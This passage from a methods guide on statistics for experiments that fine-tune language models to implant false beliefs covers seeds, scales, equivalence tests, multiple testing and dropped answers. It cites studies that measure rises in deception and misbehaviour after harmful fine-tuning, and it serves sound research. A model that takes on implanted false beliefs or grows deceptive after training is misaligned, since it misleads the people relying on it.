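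Training with new seeds shows whether the same documents would have the same effect again, but new corpora are needed to test whether the effect holds for other documents making the same claim. One cake corpus might quote dozens of invented experts and another hardly any, and the model could become credulous because of the experts. A conclusion about false claims in general would also require testing several claims, such as the 24 that Slocum and colleagues implanted.

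Wu and colleagues calculate their intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random with replacement 2,000 times and taking the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. For Llama-3.2-3B, the trained belief's share of choices rose by 16.9 points. Redrawing only the questionnaire items gives an interval from 13.3 to 20.8. Redrawing the adapters first and then the items gives 10.5 to 23.8, which is nearly twice as wide.

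This model had only six adapters, one for each belief and all trained with the same seed. The wider interval therefore mixes differences between beliefs with differences between training runs, and it is probably still too narrow because there are so few adapters to resample. Llama-3.1-8B had three seeds for each belief, and its interval over 18 adapters (17.3 to 27.6) is only slightly wider than its interval over items (19.0 to 27.6). Neither kind of interval covers variation between corpora, because each belief had only one corpus.

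Domingues and colleagues trained each model once per dataset and redrew only the test items. They score misalignment from 0 (no change from the untouched model) to 1 (the worst possible result). Their intervals for Qwen3-32B (0.192 to 0.202) and Gemma-3-4B (0.210 to 0.223) do not overlap, but training with a second seed could easily move either model's score by more than the gap between the intervals. They acknowledge that the intervals omit this uncertainty.

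In one of their controls, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control model scored above 0.090. The secure-code dataset was the only control that did not reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart, so training on code in general may have caused part of the shift. With only one run, it is equally possible that the run was unusual. Hunter and colleagues report the lowest and highest result for each trait across three neutral runs per model, but they ran the training for each target trait only once.

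### Percentage points and log-odds

Researchers can express an effect as a difference in percentage points or in log-odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. The two measures usually agree in the middle of the range but can lead to opposite conclusions near 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose the researcher repeats the cake study on two models to see which shows more spillover.

| Made-up companies called real (invented) | After placebo | After target | Content effect, points | Content effect, log-odds |
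|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 8% | +6 | +1.45 |
| Model B | 40% | 52% | +12 | +0.49 |

In points, the effect on model B is twice as large. In log-odds, the effect on model A is three times as large.

The choice between percentage points and log-odds can change the sign of an average. If one question rises from 1 to 6 per cent and another falls from 60 to 50 per cent, the average change is −2.5 percentage points but +0.72 in log-odds.

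The choice of scale also matters in Domingues and colleagues' results. They divide each rise in misbehaviour by the headroom, the distance between the starting rate and 100 per cent. Averaged over their datasets, deception rose by 17.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 12.3 points in Gemma-4-31B. Gemma started at about 70 per cent and had less room to rise, so its headroom score was slightly higher, at 0.425 compared with Qwen's 0.408. They also publish the starting rates and raw differences, so readers can check how much the conversion matters.

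Log-odds also magnify small errors in scores near 0 or 100. With the conversion that Hunter and colleagues use for judge scores, a change from 0 to 1 out of 100 is a shift of 1.11 in log-odds, slightly more than a change from 50 to 75. A judge whose scores vary between 0 and 1 can therefore produce an apparent shift in a trait the model never displays.

Percentage points are better for describing how many answers would change in use, and log-odds are better for comparing how strongly training pushed models that had different rates before training. Choosing the scale before seeing the results removes the temptation to report whichever gives the more striking effect. In the cake study, the choice matters little for made-up companies, since the procedure effect is 1.95 in log-odds and the content effect is only 0.09.

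### Showing that there was no spillover

A non-significant test does not show that an effect is absent, because a small study can miss real effects. In *Form, Not Content?*, the adapter trained on genuine pairs tied with no adapter (p = 1.0), but this does not show that the two are equivalent. In the paper's comparison of prompts, the model solved 10 of 40 tasks with the error information and 12 with the placebo. Counts this small rule out little. If they came from independent samples, a rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of the information would run from 25 percentage points worse to 15 better.

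To support a claim of no spillover, the researcher first sets a margin, the largest effect too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, of whether the effect is above minus the margin and whether it is below plus the margin. Both tests pass at the 5 per cent level exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between those two limits.

Wu and colleagues use a margin of 5 points. They had trained their three largest models with the weights stored at lower precision to save memory, which might have affected the results. In Llama-3.1-8B, lower precision changed the shift by −1.1 points, with a 90 per cent interval from −2.8 to 0.6. The whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, which supports the claim that precision made no important difference.

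In the cake study, the content effect on made-up companies was 2 points. Each arm has a standard error of 2.0, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.0² + 2.0²), or 2.8. With five corpora per arm, the 90 per cent interval runs from −3.3 to 7.3. The study has not shown spillover from the content, because the interval includes zero, but it has not ruled it out either, because the interval extends beyond 5 points.

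If the analysis included only the noise from the questions, the interval would run from 0.5 to 3.5, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the study had ruled out any spillover large enough to matter. Ignoring the variation between models can therefore produce false claims of absence as well as false claims of an effect.

If the estimate stayed at 2 points, 15 corpora per arm would narrow the interval to between −0.8 and 4.8, just inside the margin. Pairing the corpora might achieve this with fewer. Each library corpus could copy the document types and lengths of one cake corpus and share its seeds. The researcher would analyse the differences within pairs. Pairing would help only if those shared features cause much of the variation.

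The margin should depend on how the result will be used. For example, it could be the smallest rise in credulity that would make a model organism unsuitable for testing auditors. It also depends on the scale, because a rise of five percentage points may be negligible for a rate of 40 per cent but more than triples a rate of 2 per cent.

### Testing many outcomes

Most spillover studies test far more than four outcomes. If a researcher tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level and none of them has changed, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

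A common remedy limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the effects a study reports. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × k ÷ m, where k is its position in the list. That result and all those before it count as discoveries. With 20 outcomes, the threshold is 0.0025 for the smallest p-value and 0.0125 for the fifth smallest.

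The correction is reliable only if the p-values that go into it are. Wu and colleagues tested 17 behavioural measures for each of three pairs of opposite beliefs, or 51 effects. In the first set of adapters, 43 of the 51 had a corrected p-value below 0.001. They computed these p-values by redrawing only the items, and they call the values optimistic.

One of the 43 was how much more often the "incapable" model changed its answer after pushback than the "capable" model. The difference was 37.3, 11.3 and 47.1 points in three seeds of Llama-3.1-8B, but practically zero in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Wu and colleagues therefore also required an effect to have the same sign in further sets of adapters, and to be largest in every set for the pair of beliefs they had named in advance. They single out two predictions as holding in all five sets: stating a need less often and answering "I don't know"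 more often.

Combining all the outcomes into one score avoids multiple tests but can hide real changes. Domingues and colleagues compared their eight measures of misbehaviour with the single rate that most earlier studies report, which comes from eight general questions. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight measures. A researcher can instead name a few main outcomes beforehand and present the rest as exploratory.

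To claim that none of 20 outcomes changed, the researcher needs all 20 intervals to lie inside their margins, but doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. A correction is necessary if the researcher claims absence only for the outcomes that pass.

### Questions that drop out

Fine-tuned models sometimes give incoherent answers, and researchers usually exclude these from scoring. If training makes a model incoherent mainly on certain kinds of question, the arms are scored on different sets of questions.

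Suppose there are 100 questions about made-up companies. Sixty use obviously odd names, and models call those companies real 10 per cent of the time. The other 40 use plausible names, and models call those companies real 50 per cent of the time. The placebo-trained model answers every question coherently and calls 26 of the 100 companies real. The target-trained model has the same tendencies but is incoherent on 30 of the 40 plausible names. Excluding those 30 answers leaves 70 companies, of which it calls 11 real, or 16 per cent. It therefore appears 10 percentage points less likely to call a made-up company real.

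Comparing the models only on the 70 questions that both answered coherently removes the false difference, since the placebo-trained model would also call about 11 of those companies real. Domingues and colleagues ran this check on their benchmark, where the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 points in Qwen3-8B and 23.0 in Ministral-3-14B. They recalculated 752 shifts, each for one combination of model, dataset and behaviour, using only the items scored both before and after fine-tuning. The new values had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the originals, so the dropped items did not affect how the shifts ranked by size.

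A rank correlation would also be 1.00 if every shift had shrunk by half, so the sizes are worth comparing too. The check also cannot show what a model would have said on the questions where its answers are missing. The researcher can bound this by counting all the missing answers first towards the rate and then against it. In the example, this would put the target-trained model's rate between 11 and 41 per cent. When the bounds are that far apart, the main result is the loss of coherence.

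Coherent answers can also be wrong because the model has lost ability, which could explain the errors about bread dough. Domingues and colleagues tested for this in the four behaviours they score against a correct answer. Loss of ability correlated only weakly with the rise in misbehaviour, with correlations of at most 0.27 in absolute value. The harmful datasets lowered ability by only 1.5 points more than their controls did, while the difference in misbehaviour was much larger.

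### Spillover per unit of installation

Dividing spillover by installation can be a very misleading way to compare training methods, though it seems a fair way to adjust for how strongly each one installs a belief. Suppose the researcher keeps the total at 40,000 documents and varies how many are about cakes, with library documents making up the rest.

| Cake documents (invented) | Rise in target belief, points | Rise in made-up companies called real, points | Ratio |
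|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 15 | 25 | 1.67 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 26 | 0.52 |
| 40,000 | 79 | 27 | 0.34 |

The rise in credulity hardly changes with the dose, because nearly all of it is a procedure effect, but the ratio makes small doses look five times as harmful relative to the belief they install. Subtracting the placebo first fixes this, but the ratio is still unstable when installation is weak, because the denominator is close to zero.

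A ratio can also rise while the effect of interest falls. This happened with Llama-3.1-8B when Wu and colleagues repeated their comparison of easier and harder training replies after matching the two sets for emotional intensity.

| Training replies | Shift at the trained level, points | Shift at untrained levels, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief easier to infer | 24.1 | 20.6 | 0.86 |
| Belief harder to infer | 14.4 | 17.8 | 1.24 |

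The harder replies had less effect at the untrained levels, but their ratio of untrained to trained effect is 44 per cent higher because their effect at the trained level fell by a larger proportion.

Hunter and colleagues report that the average change in other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the target trait (median ratio 0.27). They average absolute changes, so random variation adds to the measured spillover instead of cancelling out. Even a run with no true spillover would have a ratio above zero.

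The researcher can learn more from a dose curve, made by training models at several doses with each method and plotting the content effect on the unrelated outcome against the content effect on the target belief. Comparing the curves at the same level of belief shows which method causes more spillover. Nutter and colleagues' finding of almost no reality drift when the documents come before post-training is informative because the model still believed in the target entities about as firmly. The comparison is sound only at levels of belief that both methods reach. It also becomes unreliable near 100 per cent, where the belief score can no longer rise but spillover still can.

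The filler used to make up a smaller dose also matters. Wu and colleagues diluted replies expressing a negative belief with either neutral replies or replies expressing the other two negative beliefs. With the same number of target replies, the model's preference for the target belief over the other two fell by 6.2 points more when the filler expressed those two beliefs. A dose curve may therefore look different when the filler is library documents than when it is documents about another false claim.

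The curve should also include runs in which the belief barely took hold. Hunter and colleagues left out 24 such runs of their 240. That is reasonable for studying what successful training does, but it omits some of the results a developer using the same recipe would get.

### What a report should state

- The target claim, and the consequences that the researcher expected to change, as written down before testing.
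- How the placebo corpus differs from the target corpus in generator, genre, length and tokens, and how far training moved the weights in each arm.
- The number of corpora, seeds and models in each arm, including runs in which the belief did not take hold.
- The raw rate for every outcome in every arm, alongside any converted scale.
- The procedure effect and the content effect, with intervals that cover variation between corpora and models as well as between questions.
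- Every outcome tested, including those that showed nothing, and the correction for testing many.
- The margin behind any claim of no spillover, and when the researcher set it.
- The share of answers dropped in each arm, and the result on the questions that all arms answered coherently.
- The spillover at each dose, next to the level of belief reached at that dose.
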